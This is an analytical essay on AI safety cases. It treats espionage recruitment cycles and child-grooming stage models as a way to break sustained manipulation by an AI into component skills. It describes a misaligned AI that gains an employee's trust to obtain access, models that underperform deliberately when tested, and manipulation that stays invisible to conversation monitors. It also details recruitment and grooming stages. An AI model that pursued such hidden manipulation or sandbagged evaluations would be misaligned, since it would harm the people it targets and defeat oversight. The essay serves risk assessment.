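# Espionage recruitment and grooming stages as a list of skills for judging whether an AI could sustain manipulation

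## Why break sustained manipulation into skills

Companies increasingly use large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, alongside their staff, and an employee may talk with the same model every working day for months. Before such a deployment, an assessor has to judge whether the model is safe to use. The assessor might receive a claim such as "This model could not, over three months, get an employee who has access to confidential files to hand them over."

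The claim rules out a case of sustained manipulation, which means pursuing a hidden goal by influencing the same person over many conversations, using methods that person would object to if they saw them. A criminal or a foreign intelligence service might use the model this way. The model might also pursue a goal that its developers never intended. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi et al., 2025) focuses on that possibility, and describes a system that earns credibility inside an AI company through useful research help and gradually uses it to gain wider access. The claim about the employee has to hold in either case, because it concerns what the model can do.

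### What the claim asserts

A claim of this kind normally belongs to a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable in a given use. The practice began formally in the British nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and AI researchers have adopted it along with much of its vocabulary. The use matters because a model that is acceptable for translating manuals may not be acceptable as a confidant that finance staff talk to every day.

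In the safety case, the claim about the employee is an inability argument, which means that the model is argued to be safe in some respect because it could not cause the harm even if it tried. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes this kind of argument and three others. A control argument is that safeguards would stop the model. A trustworthiness argument is that the model could cause the harm but will not. A deference argument relies on the judgement of other AI systems that have earned trust.

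Inability is the simplest of these to understand, but in one way the most demanding, because it must hold even without safeguards. Clymer and colleagues want the model to be incapable even on an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power, and to fail the test tasks even after extra training on them. A model's refusal to manipulate anyone is therefore no evidence of inability. Refusal reflects willingness rather than ability, and further training or a clever user can often remove it.

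Such arguments may not work for much longer. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would rely on a model's inability to cause harm, and that later ones could not, because sufficiently capable systems would cross the capability thresholds. But developers still argue from inability. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google accepts the risk of a model that reaches none of the listed capability levels, because the model should lack the capabilities needed to contribute substantially to serious harm. Harmful manipulation is one of the listed domains.

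Researchers also define "manipulation" differently. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, use "persuasion" for any influence meant to change a person's beliefs or behaviour. In their terms, rational persuasion offers facts and reasons without hiding its aim. Manipulation deliberately bypasses the person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts, and includes deception. Akbulut's group treats coercion separately, but Dassanayake and colleagues count bribes and threats as manipulation. They also include sound-looking arguments if a misaligned system uses them to steer an employee into harm.

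The wider reading is more useful in the case of the employee with the files. An employee who sells documents to a friend of three months may reason clearly about the price. This is still sustained manipulation, because the friendship had a purpose from the start that the employee did not know about.

### What a persuasion score leaves open

Persuasion experiments, the natural evidence to consider, establish that current models are persuasive in a single text conversation, but the claim about the employee needs other evidence. In the usual design, participants rate their agreement with a statement before and after talking with a model, and the researchers compare the shift with that of people who chatted about something neutral. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) used this design across some 16,000 conversations. Their AI systems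 moved opinions further than laypeople, professional canvassers and elite competitive debaters did, beating the debaters by 4.6 points on a 100-point scale. Among people who began opposed to a policy, 48% supported it after talking with the AI.

The score does not refute the claim either. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, the partners were strangers, and the opinions concerned public policy, which participants could reconsider without consequence. When the researchers followed up with the participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That decay offers a developer little reassurance, because the employee needs to be willing on only one afternoon, and a manipulator who talks to them every day can renew whatever fades. Hackenburg and colleagues leave the question of whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect to future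 work.

The source of the AI's advantage is another reason for caution. The models lost their advantage over the best-prepared debaters when the researchers limited them to human message lengths and writing speeds. Persuasive effect closely followed the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation, whether or not the claims were accurate. Presenting many factual claims can evidently change someone's view on policy, but it is harder to see how it would lead someone to betray an employer.

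*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether persuasion that changes opinions also changes actions. Models urged British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the larger of two experiments, the conversations raised signing by 19.7 percentage points, so models can move people to act. But across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the other experiment, the effect on support for a petition had almost no correlation with the effect on signing it (r = 0.05). An approach heavy on information did well at changing attitudes but was the least effective at producing signatures. The effects on behaviour were also concentrated among people who already sympathised with the cause, and an employee presumably does not start out sympathetic to leaking files. If anything, this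 supports the developer's claim, but only slightly, because signing a petition takes little effort and the conversations lasted about seven minutes.

Counting manipulative tactics is not enough to judge whether an AI could sustain manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 participants, some of whom talked with a model instructed to use tactics such as appeals to fear or false urgency. In the public policy studies, such tactics appeared in 30.3% of that model's responses, compared with 8.8% when the model had a covert goal but no instruction to manipulate. The heavier use often made no detectable difference to what participants believed or did. Results also varied between finance, health and public policy, and between India and the two Western countries in the sample. A score from one setting is therefore weak evidence about another, and none of the settings studied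 resembles manipulation sustained over three months in an office.

A realistic three-month experiment, in which a real employee leaks real files, would be unethical. A harmless version would face two problems that *Long-term Measurements* (2026) describes for long controlled studies. Participants drop out, and people who know that researchers are logging their conversations may behave differently. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of what is feasible. Italian adults each debated one topic with the same model in four weekly sessions. Of the 2,644 people who registered, 814 finished all four sessions, and 770 remained after quality checks. The dataset is useful, but it is far from a test of whether an AI could sustain manipulation, because the models had no secret aim and the outcomes were self-reported opinions and a hypothetical gift to charity.

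### Splitting the process into steps

If nobody can test sustained manipulation as a whole, the assessor has to argue from its parts. In capability decomposition, the assessor splits a harmful process into its necessary steps and looks for one that the system can neither do nor avoid. Dassanayake and colleagues call this an indirect inability argument. In a direct one, the model attempts the full attack under realistic test conditions and fails.

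Cybersecurity offers a familiar precedent in Lockheed Martin's *Enhancing Cybersecurity with Cyber Kill Chain®*, which presents seven steps that an intruder must complete to reach an objective. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) used that chain in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* to decide which abilities of AI models most needed testing.

The logic is easy to write down. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, treat a chain of required steps as an AND-gate, meaning that all of them must succeed. The chance that the whole process succeeds is then

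P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where each p is the chance of completing that step given that all the earlier ones have succeeded. If a single p is close to zero, P is close to zero too, however good the system is at everything else. This is the attraction for a developer, who needs to establish one reliable failure and can leave the other steps alone.

The trouble is that a step often has more than one route through it. Where either of two independent routes will do (an OR-gate), the chance of getting past the step is

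p = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

where a and b are the chances of success by each route. Suppose a is 0.1 and b is 0.5. Then p is 0.55, and an assessor who had tested only the harder route would have thought the step more than five times as difficult as it is. Manipulation gives plenty of room for this mistake. A human manipulator with time for a handful of people has to choose them well. A model that can talk with the entire staff at once, without tiring, might choose badly and still find someone.

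An inability argument therefore needs a bottleneck skill in a strict sense, meaning a skill that has no substitute and without which the whole process fails. Risk analysts use the word more loosely. For Rodriguez and colleagues, a bottleneck is a stage that presents the attacker with significant hurdles, and *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) includes any point where intervention would disrupt the process most, or where AI would help an attacker most. Those are sensible places to put defences, but a slow and expensive stage may still be passable, so finding one doesn't show that an AI could not sustain manipulation.

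A more basic objection is that the split itself may be wrong. Dassanayake and colleagues consider indirect arguments generally weaker than direct ones because they also assume that the list of capabilities covers every way the model might succeed. They add that strength in one capability can make up for weakness in another. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) addresses the same problem in cybersecurity by making the completeness of the breakdown a separate claim in the safety case, which needs its own support. This lets an assessor challenge the assumption, though it doesn't make the assumption true.

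Splitting the skills more finely doesn't necessarily help either. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends dividing steps until an expert can estimate each one, but also warns that experts who estimate very narrow components may each have a different mechanism in mind. A list of 40 narrow skills could therefore look rigorous even if each rating described a slightly different process.

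### Why espionage and grooming

Studying people who have completed the process, in espionage recruitment and in grooming, helps identify the necessary steps. In espionage recruitment, a case officer (the intelligence officer who recruits and runs a source) gets someone with access to secrets to supply them. Grooming means preparing a person, and often those around them, for abuse and for silence about it. Both usually take a long time and serve a definite goal, which the manipulator hides for much of the way. Both are also comparatively well documented, espionage recruitment through spy trials and published intelligence training material, and grooming through research with survivors and offenders.

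Espionage recruitment and grooming differ greatly in their victims and their harm. A recruited source is normally an adult, who may come to understand the arrangement and agree to it, and much of the damage falls on a state or on the people the source exposes. The best-studied victims of grooming are children, who cannot consent, and the abuse itself is the harm. The comparison covers only the order of the steps and what each one requires of the person carrying it out.

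Because espionage recruitment and grooming differ so much, comparing them helps identify the skills that sustained manipulation requires. A skill that appears only in espionage may be a habit of that trade. If untrained offenders acting without an organisation also need it, it more probably belongs to sustained manipulation in general. However, both records lean toward cases that somebody discovered. Every manipulator in them is also human, so a step that looks unavoidable there might be avoidable for a machine.

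### The assessor's procedure

The assessor's work on the claim runs in five steps.

1. Describe the processes. The assessor sets out the stages of recruitment and of grooming as the prevention and counterintelligence literature records them, including the points at which attempts fail.
2. Extract the skills. For each stage, the assessor asks what someone must be able to do to get through it, merges the answers where both processes call for the same ability, and checks the list against published frameworks for AI manipulation.
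3. Rate the evidence for each skill. Evidence that models lack a skill is very different from an absence of studies, and only the former supports an inability argument. Even a failed test counts for little unless the testers worked hard to draw the ability out, because a model may deliberately underperform when it recognises an evaluation.
4. Combine the ratings. Here the assessor works out which skills the process needs jointly, which have substitutes, and whether any bottleneck skill remains.
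5. Decide whether to accept the claim, reject it or send it back for narrower wording.

Sending it back will often be reasonable. The claim about the employee doesn't specify what tools the model has, whether "an employee" means one named person or anyone on the payroll, or what probability "could not" implies. Dassanayake and colleagues give an example of a testable threshold for direct arguments: 99% confidence that the model succeeds less than 0.1% of the time on each test task. Whether 0.1% is low enough depends on how many employees the model will talk to.

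## The espionage recruitment cycle, stage by stage

The CIA teaches recruitment as a procedure and has published enough about it for an outsider to follow it. *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment* (Burkett, 2013) sets out the procedure in the agency's own journal, *Studies in Intelligence*. Burkett wanted to change how the CIA trains its case officers, so he describes the standard doctrine largely to criticise part of it.

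Intelligence services recruited spies before they had a doctrine for it. The Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the CIA's wartime predecessor, gave recruiting and handling only two of the 50 blocks of instruction in its advanced course, and left its officers to work out for themselves much of what is now considered the first steps. The modern cycle has six stages: spotting, assessing, developing, recruiting, training and handling, and either turning the source over to another officer or ending the relationship.

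### What each stage requires

Spotting starts when analysts or policymakers say what information their government lacks, and the case officer looks for people who might have it. A mistake at this stage can go unnoticed for a long time, because an officer can build an excellent relationship with someone who has no useful information.

During assessment, the officer checks whether the person has "placement and access", meaning a position near the information and a way to get it. The officer also begins to work out the person's motives, vulnerabilities and suitability for secret work. The OSS warned trainees that one bad source could put a whole organisation at risk, so good access does not make up for misjudging the person.

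In the development stage, the officer builds a relationship with the person, using it to check the assessment and see how the person responds to a first request for information. Burkett describes an officer who goes from associate to friend and later to confidant. The classic early request is for an internal telephone directory, which is not public but not very sensitive. Development fails if the person enjoys the friendship but never supplies anything, or grows suspicious and reports the contact.

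The next stage is recruitment, when the person agrees to spy. Burkett emphasizes how strange this decision is. A source risks prison or death and, if exposed, will probably lose their job and reputation and perhaps their family, in return for rewards they cannot openly enjoy. A refusal is also hard to undo, since the person may now know that the officer works in intelligence. OSS guidance treated refusal as likely enough to plan for.

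A recruited source has to keep performing in an ordinary job while secretly doing a second one. During training and handling, the case officer assigns tasks, debriefs the source and teaches them to avoid detection. Many sources burn out, break down or decide they cannot go on. Some stop producing intelligence, and others make so many mistakes that the officer suspends the relationship for the safety of both. Burkett's measures of an officer's influence suggest that earlier signs of trouble are a source putting some subjects off limits, concealing where information came from or ignoring instructions.

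Burkett says least about the last stage, the handover to a new case officer. Case officers change posts, and a source may work with several of them, so the departing officer has to pass on their authority to someone the source doesn't know. A source who was loyal to one officer may not accept the next.

The stages are listed separately, but they overlap. Assessment continues throughout development, and Burkett expects a warmer relationship to reveal more about where a person feels undervalued. A recruiter who works over months can therefore correct a poor first assessment.

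### Two accounts of why people spy

Burkett writes that CIA case officers, when asked why people spy, will answer MICE: money, ideology, compromise and ego. "Compromise" covers blackmail and other coercion, and "ego" includes the wish for revenge on an employer. The OSS had told its officers, in capital letters, not to try to buy people. That warning lost much of its force during the Cold War, and money is now the first motive that comes to mind.

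Burkett thinks MICE misleads officers, partly because it may explain how someone starts spying but is much weaker at explaining why they continue. Ana Montes, an American defence analyst, spied for Cuba for more than 16 years while living only on her government salary. A grudge or a debt might lead someone to start spying, but Burkett doubts that it would keep them spying for decades.

Burkett also argues that the framework damages the relationship it is meant to explain. An officer who believes that a source cooperates for money will try to control the source with money, which makes a committed source feel like hired help. Burkett quotes Christopher Felix, a post-war operations officer who often saw American colleagues cut off funds to enforce discipline. In Felix's experience, this often led to highly unreliable information.

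Coercion produces even worse sources. People who spy under threat tend to be resentful and do only enough to avoid punishment. Abroad, they also have more opportunities to double-cross or attack their case officer. CIA training discourages coercion, although Burkett notes that American police regularly use it on informants, whom they can offer a choice between cooperation and jail.

In place of MICE, Burkett proposes six principles of influence from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, under the mnemonic RASCLS. They are

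- reciprocation, the sense that a favour must be returned;
- authority, or deference to people who seem to have standing and knowledge;
- scarcity, which makes an opportunity more attractive when it may not last;
- commitment and consistency, the wish to act in line with what one has already said or done;
- liking, especially for people who resemble us;
- social proof, which is the habit of judging what is right by what others do.

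Pyotr Popov, a Soviet military intelligence officer who began selling secrets to the Americans in Vienna in 1953, shows the difference. Under MICE, his motive was money, which he needed to support a wife and a mistress. Burkett adds that Popov's case officer reminded him of an admired older brother and helped him look competent at his job. The case officer also encouraged Popov's belief that the Soviet state had betrayed the peasants.

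This description is richer, but Burkett's evidence doesn't show that the model is more effective. The experiments behind Cialdini's principles concerned everyday compliance, such as agreeing to a smaller request after hearing a larger one. Burkett doesn't compare groups of officers trained in the two ways. He reinterprets famous cases after the fact, and six principles this broad will fit almost any long relationship. His account is still more useful for drawing up a list of skills, because it describes the influence a case officer must be able to exert rather than the source's motives.

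### Aldrich Ames

Burkett's best example is Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow for nine years. In his case, the recruiting side skipped half the cycle. The fullest official account is the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994), which relies heavily on an internal CIA inquiry that included interviews with more than 300 people, including Ames.

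By 1985 Ames ran the CIA branch that checked Soviet operations for signs of betrayal, which gave him access to the agency's cases involving Soviet intelligence officers. He was also getting divorced and had debts, although he later called his position "not a truly desperate situation". On 16 April he walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington and left an envelope for the senior KGB officer there. It described two or three Soviets who had offered to work for the CIA. The CIA believed the KGB controlled them, so Ames thought he was selling the KGB information it already had. He enclosed a page from an internal staff directory with his name highlighted and asked for $50,000, but did not propose further contact. The KGB paid him on 17 May.

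Ames chose the KGB as his buyer, supplied proof of his own access and named the price. The KGB had not spotted him, assessed him in advance or spent time developing him. Meanwhile, the CIA was attempting the ordinary cycle on Sergey Chuvakhin, a Soviet diplomat. It had approved Ames's meetings with Chuvakhin so that Ames could assess him as a possible source, but Chuvakhin became the go-between who delivered the KGB's cash.

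Accounts differ on how Ames's single sale became a lasting relationship. Burkett follows the memoir of Victor Cherkashin, the KGB's counterintelligence chief at the embassy. According to the memoir, Cherkashin made no threats. He told Ames that the KGB cared above all about his safety, but could not protect him from informers whose names it did not know. Ames then wrote out a list of almost every CIA source in the Soviet Union. Burkett thinks flattery, a sense of partnership and the prospect of steady pay influenced him.

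Ames remembered it differently. He told investigators that he handed over the names on 13 June, in several pounds of documents, without any prompting from the KGB or any promise of more money. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reports this without mentioning a persuasive conversation. Both versions give self-protection as a reason, and Ames admitted that he wanted to eliminate the people best placed to expose him, but the versions differ on whose idea it was. In Cherkashin's, a skilled recruiter turned a petty fraud into a catastrophe for the CIA, while in Ames's, he volunteered for a second time.

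Neither witness is reliable enough to settle the matter. Cherkashin was a retired officer writing his memoirs, with good reason to remember his own work as brilliant, and Ames said of those weeks that it was "as if I were sleepwalking". Ames also spoke of having crossed a line and never being able to step back. That fits Burkett's principle of commitment and consistency, but he could have felt that way without Cherkashin's influence.

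Ames's later handling is clearer. By May 1989 the KGB had paid him more than $1.8 million and set aside another $900,000. It had also put him in serious danger, because Soviet authorities arrested the sources he had named so quickly that by the end of 1985 the CIA knew something was badly wrong. Ames said that his handlers apologised and explained that their political leaders had left them little choice. The relationship continued until the FBI arrested him in February 1994.

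Ames knew from the first day whom he was dealing with and what they wanted, so an assessor can learn more from his case about directing a willing person than about deceiving one. Ames had also been a case officer himself. His superiors in Turkey judged him unsuited to field work, and he developed few sources in Mexico, but he earned the best appraisals of his career in New York, where he handled two important Soviet sources the CIA already had. One man's record is weak evidence, but it suggests that a person can be poor at recruiting sources but good at handling them.

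### Recruitment through job advertisements

A more recent form of recruitment hides its purpose for much longer. According to MI5's *Five Eyes Joint Bulletin* (2026), agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly warned on 3 June 2026, in *Safeguarding Our Secrets*, that Chinese military intelligence officers pose as recruiters for consultancies, think tanks or personnel firms outside China.

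The bulletin describes five steps. The supposed recruiters advertise for analysts on professional networking and freelance sites, then rank the résumés by how likely each applicant is to have access to sensitive information. If they interview a candidate, they do so by video or another virtual channel, and may ask about government contacts or military duties. Next, the candidate writes a trial report on a subject such as trade or defence in the Indo-Pacific. The recruiters then say that the client needs more privileged material for further reports, and at some point they usually move the conversation to an encrypted app. They pay from a few hundred to several thousand dollars per report, and offer more for more sensitive information.

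One week later the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had seized 13 web domains of this type. According to the seizure affidavit, the people running them began setting up fake consultancies in November 2023. They used stolen identities and AI-generated photographs, and had recruits sign contracts and confidentiality agreements to make the business look legitimate. They pressed candidates for "insider" information. These are allegations, and the people behind the sites have denied that any foreign government was involved.

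Press coverage describes a steady progression from open-source reports to secrets. intelNews' *Probe uncovers network of fake websites enticing Westerners to spy for China* (2026), summarising an investigation by *The Guardian*, describes rising payments for open, then sensitive and "eventually classified" information. The official texts support most of this, describing the trial report, the later demand for privileged material and the higher pay. The bulletin also reports that cases of this kind have led to prosecutions, lost jobs and revoked security clearances. But neither text follows one recruit from the first report to a classified document, or gives the number of applicants who dropped out.

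Most of the cycle is still recognisable here, in a different order and at much lower cost. Applicants spot themselves by answering the advertisement. Ranking the résumés is a crude assessment, and the trial report serves the same purpose as the telephone directory. Recruitment in Burkett's sense, the moment when someone knowingly agrees to spy, may disappear. *Safeguarding our secrets*, guidance that the Government of Canada published alongside the bulletin, notes that recruiters may never reveal whom they work for, so the recruit can deny having known. This approach is much closer to sustained manipulation than the Ames case.

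It also weakens a developer's possible argument that recruitment depends on meeting face to face. In-person contact was normal in the past. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), a study for the US Defense Department, found that meetings accounted for 57% of the publicly reported ways in which American spies active since 1990 passed on information. But the bulletin describes a process that can run from advertisement to payment without a meeting, although the Canadian guidance says that some recruits are invited to meet the "clients" abroad.

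### How much of the cycle is necessary

The evidence for the six stages comes from training doctrine, memoirs and spies who were caught. Doctrine shows what instructors teach, which may differ from what works. Burkett himself recalls that a trainee who asked the reason for a rule would probably hear that the instructor had learned it that way. The cycle might describe good recruiting accurately and still leave out most of the ways people become spies.

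Herbig provides the best check on this, using public information about 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences from 1947 to 2015. We know how 207 of them began.

| When the spying began | Volunteered | A foreign service recruited them | Family or friends recruited them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 34 | 26 | 7 |
| 1980–1989 | 47 | 15 | 12 |
| 1990–2015 | 39 | 16 | 11 |
| All years | 120 (58%) | 57 (28%) | 30 (14%) |

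So a foreign intelligence service, the organisation that the cycle was written for, recruited little more than a quarter of these people.

Known cases probably exaggerate the share of volunteers. Many volunteers begin by contacting an embassy that the FBI is watching, whereas a careful intelligence service may cultivate a source for years unnoticed. In the 1980s, when volunteering was most common, the authorities caught 39% of offenders before they had passed on anything. But the bias would have to be very large for the cycle to work as a general account of recruitment. Even if investigators caught every volunteer and everyone recruited by family or friends, but missed half of those recruited by intelligence services, volunteers would still make up 45% of the total.

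Herbig also counts more than classic espionage. Her most recent group includes people who leaked secrets to the press, and a leaker may never have a handler. Including leakers also complicates her figures on motive. Money was a motive for only 28% of those who began after 1989, and 68% received no payment. These figures are weaker support for Burkett's doubts about MICE than they appear, because some of the unpaid were leakers and the authorities stopped others before they could collect.

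When a source volunteers, the service can skip the search but must still assess whether the offer is genuine. The officer has to judge a stranger's honesty quickly, from whatever proof the stranger brings. The Soviets whom Ames named in his first letter had themselves volunteered to the CIA, which thought they were plants.

Some recruiters in Russia's recent sabotage campaign in Europe do little to develop their recruits. *Responding to Russian Sabotage Financing*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes people who posed as recruits on the messaging app Telegram. Recruiters asked them for a copy of a passport or a few personal details, checked nothing and offered a list of tasks to choose from. Pay for such work ranged from a few hundred to a few thousand euros, and some saboteurs never received it. RUSI calls the recruits "disposable agents" or "agents for a day", and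 links the method to Europe's expulsion of Russian diplomats, which left Russia with fewer intelligence officers there.

Riehle (2026) objects to the word "disposable" because it draws attention away from recruits who have escaped notice and are moving on to more complex work. Two studies partly support him. Schuurman (2026), in *Mapping Russia’s covert low-level agent networks in Europe*, studied 145 of these recruits and found that more than a third had taken part in several operations. ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026), which covers 172 perpetrators and 151 incidents, found that both tasks and pay often started small and grew, in some cases ending in major arson or bombings. About 90% of the perpetrators acted with at least one other person, and friends often brought in the youngest ones. Some of these recruits are therefore developed, but only to a limited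 extent and on the job, sometimes partly by an acquaintance.

Recruiting for sabotage is also easier than recruiting someone to steal confidential files. Almost anyone can photograph a railway or set fire to a warehouse, so a recruiter who loses one candidate can message the next, whereas very few people can copy a particular set of files. The sabotage cases show that people will commit serious crimes for someone they have never met, but not that a recruiter could win over one specific person with so little effort.

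The cycle describes one route to a working source, and the assessor cannot treat its six stages as required steps. In the earlier formula, volunteering is an alternative to spotting and development, so evidence that a model was bad at both stages would not by itself support the claim about the employee with the files. This matters more if the claim covers everyone on the payroll, because some of them may already be willing to leak. If it concerns one named employee who has no wish to leak anything, most of the cycle applies roughly as Burkett describes it.

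A developer could reasonably reply that an employee who arrives determined to leak doesn't need to be manipulated, and could reword the claim to exclude that case. Ames would still be a difficult case, because he arrived willing to make one sale of information he considered worthless, and the harm came from what he did over the next nine years.

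## The documented stages of grooming

Researchers have had to reconstruct the process of grooming from survivors, convicted offenders and case records, whereas Burkett could describe recruitment from his own agency's doctrine. Winters, Kaylor and Jeglic (2021), in *Toward a Universal Definition of Child Sexual Grooming*, date the idea of grooming to the early 1980s, when law enforcement agencies noticed that some abusers were drawn to organisations that work with children and prepared for the abuse there before committing it.

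Many models followed. Winters, Jeglic and Kaylor (2020), in *Validation of the Sexual Grooming Model of Child Sexual Abusers*, found that some left out how offenders choose a child or what they do after the abuse, and that others were too complicated for the public to use. The Sexual Grooming Model, which they set out to check, covers abuse in person and has five stages:

1. Victim selection: the offender looks for a child who seems vulnerable, emotionally or because of family circumstances.
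2. Gaining access and isolation: the offender gets time with the child away from people who might intervene.
3. Trust development: the offender wins the confidence of the child, and often of the adults responsible for the child.
4. Desensitisation: the offender gradually makes sexual talk and physical contact seem normal.
5. Maintenance after abuse: the offender tries to keep the child silent and to continue the abuse.

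### How experts rated the model

Winters and colleagues collected 77 possible grooming behaviours from 51 articles and books. They then invited people who had published on the subject to rate the stages and behaviours on a four-point scale from "not relevant" to "very relevant". Of 44 people with working email addresses, 18 completed the survey. An item's content validity score is the share of experts who gave it one of the top two ratings. Items needed a score of at least 0.78, or 14 of the 18 experts.

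All five stages passed, but only 42 of the 77 behaviours did. Access, trust and desensitisation each had the support of 17 experts (0.94), while selection and maintenance each had the support of 16 (0.89).

A check like this can show that specialists recognise the same process, but not that offenders go through the stages or that grooming fails without them. Winters and colleagues call the stages "essential components" of grooming, but they asked the experts only about the stages' relevance. An assessor looking for a bottleneck skill needs to know which stages are essential.

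The evidence is also somewhat circular, because the experts came from the same literature that supplied the list. Winters and colleagues acknowledge that experts might have endorsed items because they were familiar from theory. They reply that such experts would have kept most of the list, whereas these experts rejected almost half of it. That is a fair defence of the behaviours but a weaker one of the stages, since the experts rejected none of them. Better support for the stages comes from how the experts sorted the behaviours. They could assign each behaviour to any of the five stages, to "other" or to none, and for 39 of the 42 a majority chose the stage that Winters and colleagues had predicted.

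### What survivors report

In *The Sexual Grooming Scale*, Winters and Jeglic (2021) turned the 42 behaviours into a yes-or-no questionnaire and gave it to 115 students at an American university who had experienced sexual abuse before the age of 18. Nearly all reported at least one behaviour from trust development (93.9%), desensitisation (93.0%) and victim selection (91.2%). Fewer reported one from maintenance (82.6%) or from access and isolation (64.9%). The last figure is probably lower because many of the offenders were relatives, friends or partners who already had access.

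These percentages are generous because a single behaviour was enough for a stage to count. The figure for selection is also less reliable, because Winters and Jeglic asked survivors why they believed the offender had chosen them, which a survivor can only infer. The scale doesn't record when each behaviour occurred, so the results cannot confirm the order of the stages.

Larger samples gave similar results. *New Study Finds that Sexual Grooming Present in 99% of all Cases* (Jeglic, 2024) summarises a survey of more than 1,000 survivors, who reported an average of 14.25 of the 42 behaviours. A few reported none and some as many as 36, so Jeglic argues for treating grooming as a matter of degree. Most research concerns male offenders, but *Sexual Grooming Behaviors of Females Who Perpetrate Child Sexual Abuse* covers 96 survivors of abuse by women. Between 86% and 99% of them reported each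 stage.

The pattern varies with the offender's relationship to the child. Jeglic and four co-authors compared four kinds of relationship among 918 survivors, in a study summarised in the National Children's Advocacy Center's *The Manipulation (Grooming) of Victims of Child Sexual Abuse* (2026). Offenders from the community, such as those in youth organisations, used the most grooming behaviours, especially to gain access and build trust. Abuse within the family began at a younger age and lasted longer, and survivors more often reported being told to keep it secret. Friends and romantic partners mostly abused adolescents and relied more on emotional intimacy. Acquaintances used the fewest overt grooming behaviours. Offenders seem to put their effort into whatever the existing relationship doesn't already provide.

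The 99% figure needs more caution. Older studies estimated that between 30% and 45% of offenders groom their victims, and *Prevalence and pattern of child sexual abuse among secondary adolescents*, a survey in the Nigerian city of Sokoto, found grooming in 54% of cases. The studies differ in their populations and in their thresholds for what counts as grooming. If one behaviour out of 42 is enough, and many of the 42 are things kind adults do, almost every case will qualify.

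### Ordinary kindness and hindsight

Jeglic, Winters and Johnson (2023), in *Identification of red flag child sexual grooming behaviors*, measured this overlap. They gave the questionnaire to 411 adults who had experienced childhood sexual abuse and a reworded version to 502 who had not. The second group answered about a man they had spent a lot of time with as children, such as a relative, family friend, teacher or coach.

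| Stage | Behaviours on the scale | Average reported, abuse group | Average reported, comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim selection | 9 | 3.34 | 2.05 |
| Access and isolation | 5 | 1.35 | 0.91 |
| Trust development | 10 | 4.06 | 3.07 |
| Desensitisation | 10 | 3.16 | 0.44 |
| Maintenance | 8 | 2.02 | 0.35 |
| All stages | 42 | 13.68 | 6.78 |

At least half of the comparison group reported six or more "grooming" behaviours from a man who, as far as anyone knows, meant no harm. Trust development differed little between the groups, but desensitisation was about seven times as common in the abuse group. The 99 psychologists and educators in another study, which the National Children's Advocacy Center also summarises, made the same distinction. They treated every desensitising behaviour as a warning sign, but only a little over a quarter of the relationship-building ones.

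The overlap is real, but the model still has some use. Jeglic and colleagues reply that the number and type of behaviours distinguish abuse from ordinary care. However, some of the difference they found may come from the wording of their questions. They asked survivors what the offender may have done to isolate them or gain their trust, but asked the comparison group more neutrally how the man had met them and spent time with them.

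Hindsight is a related problem. People who learn that someone has committed a sexual offence tend to overestimate how likely they would have been to predict it. Winters and Jeglic first showed this with 525 students who read short accounts of an adult's behaviour, and another team replicated the result with 156 people.

How well people recognise grooming in advance is less clear. In the experiment with 525 students, those who read about grooming put the chance that the adult would abuse the child at about 30%, compared with about 20% among those who read an account without it, so they still thought abuse unlikely. In *Stages of Sexual Grooming*, Winters and Jeglic (2016) gave 393 students one of six accounts, which contained no grooming, a single stage, or all four stages that precede abuse. The students' suspicion did not differ detectably between any of the accounts.

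Hindsight could also affect the survivor surveys, because survivors know what an adult's friendliness led to. It seems more likely to change their view of why the adult was friendly than their memory of physical contact, so the findings on desensitisation are probably more reliable than those on selection and trust. Anyone who monitors an AI system by reading its conversations faces a similar difficulty, because the conversations may show only a friendly assistant during the trust stage.

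### The surrounding adults and the dispute over definitions

A list of stages centred on the child can hide how much of grooming involves other people. In an influential 2006 definition, Craven, Brown and Gilchrist described grooming as preparing a child, the significant adults and the environment for the abuse of that child. Parents who trust an offender allow them more time with the child and are less likely to believe a complaint. Researchers also describe the grooming of whole communities or institutions, where an offender's good reputation or official position removes the need to win over each family separately.

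Winters, Kaylor and Jeglic accept all this but think the 2006 definition is too strict, because it appears to require the grooming of others in every case. The pilot survey partly supports them, since only 20% of the students said the offender had manipulated their family to gain access to them. That figure could be too low, because a child may never learn what an adult said to their parents.

At least 13 definitions of grooming existed before 2021, and Winters, Kaylor and Jeglic criticise many of them for describing it as a deliberate plan. Some offenders may not recognise their own motive until shortly before the abuse, though researchers have little evidence either way. If an offender can go through much of the process without a conscious plan, a developer can't show that a model is unable to manipulate just by showing that it doesn't plan to. This matters for AI safety because people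 in the field often assume that manipulation requires a conscious plan.

Researchers also disagree about where grooming begins and ends. Elliott, in *A Self-Regulation Model of Sexual Grooming*, excludes both choosing a victim and maintaining abuse. He argues that an offender can groom someone only after making contact, and that grooming stops being preparation once the offender has achieved the goal. The disagreement is mostly about labels, because Elliott agrees that both belong to the wider process of offending. An assessor interested in the whole process should include both.

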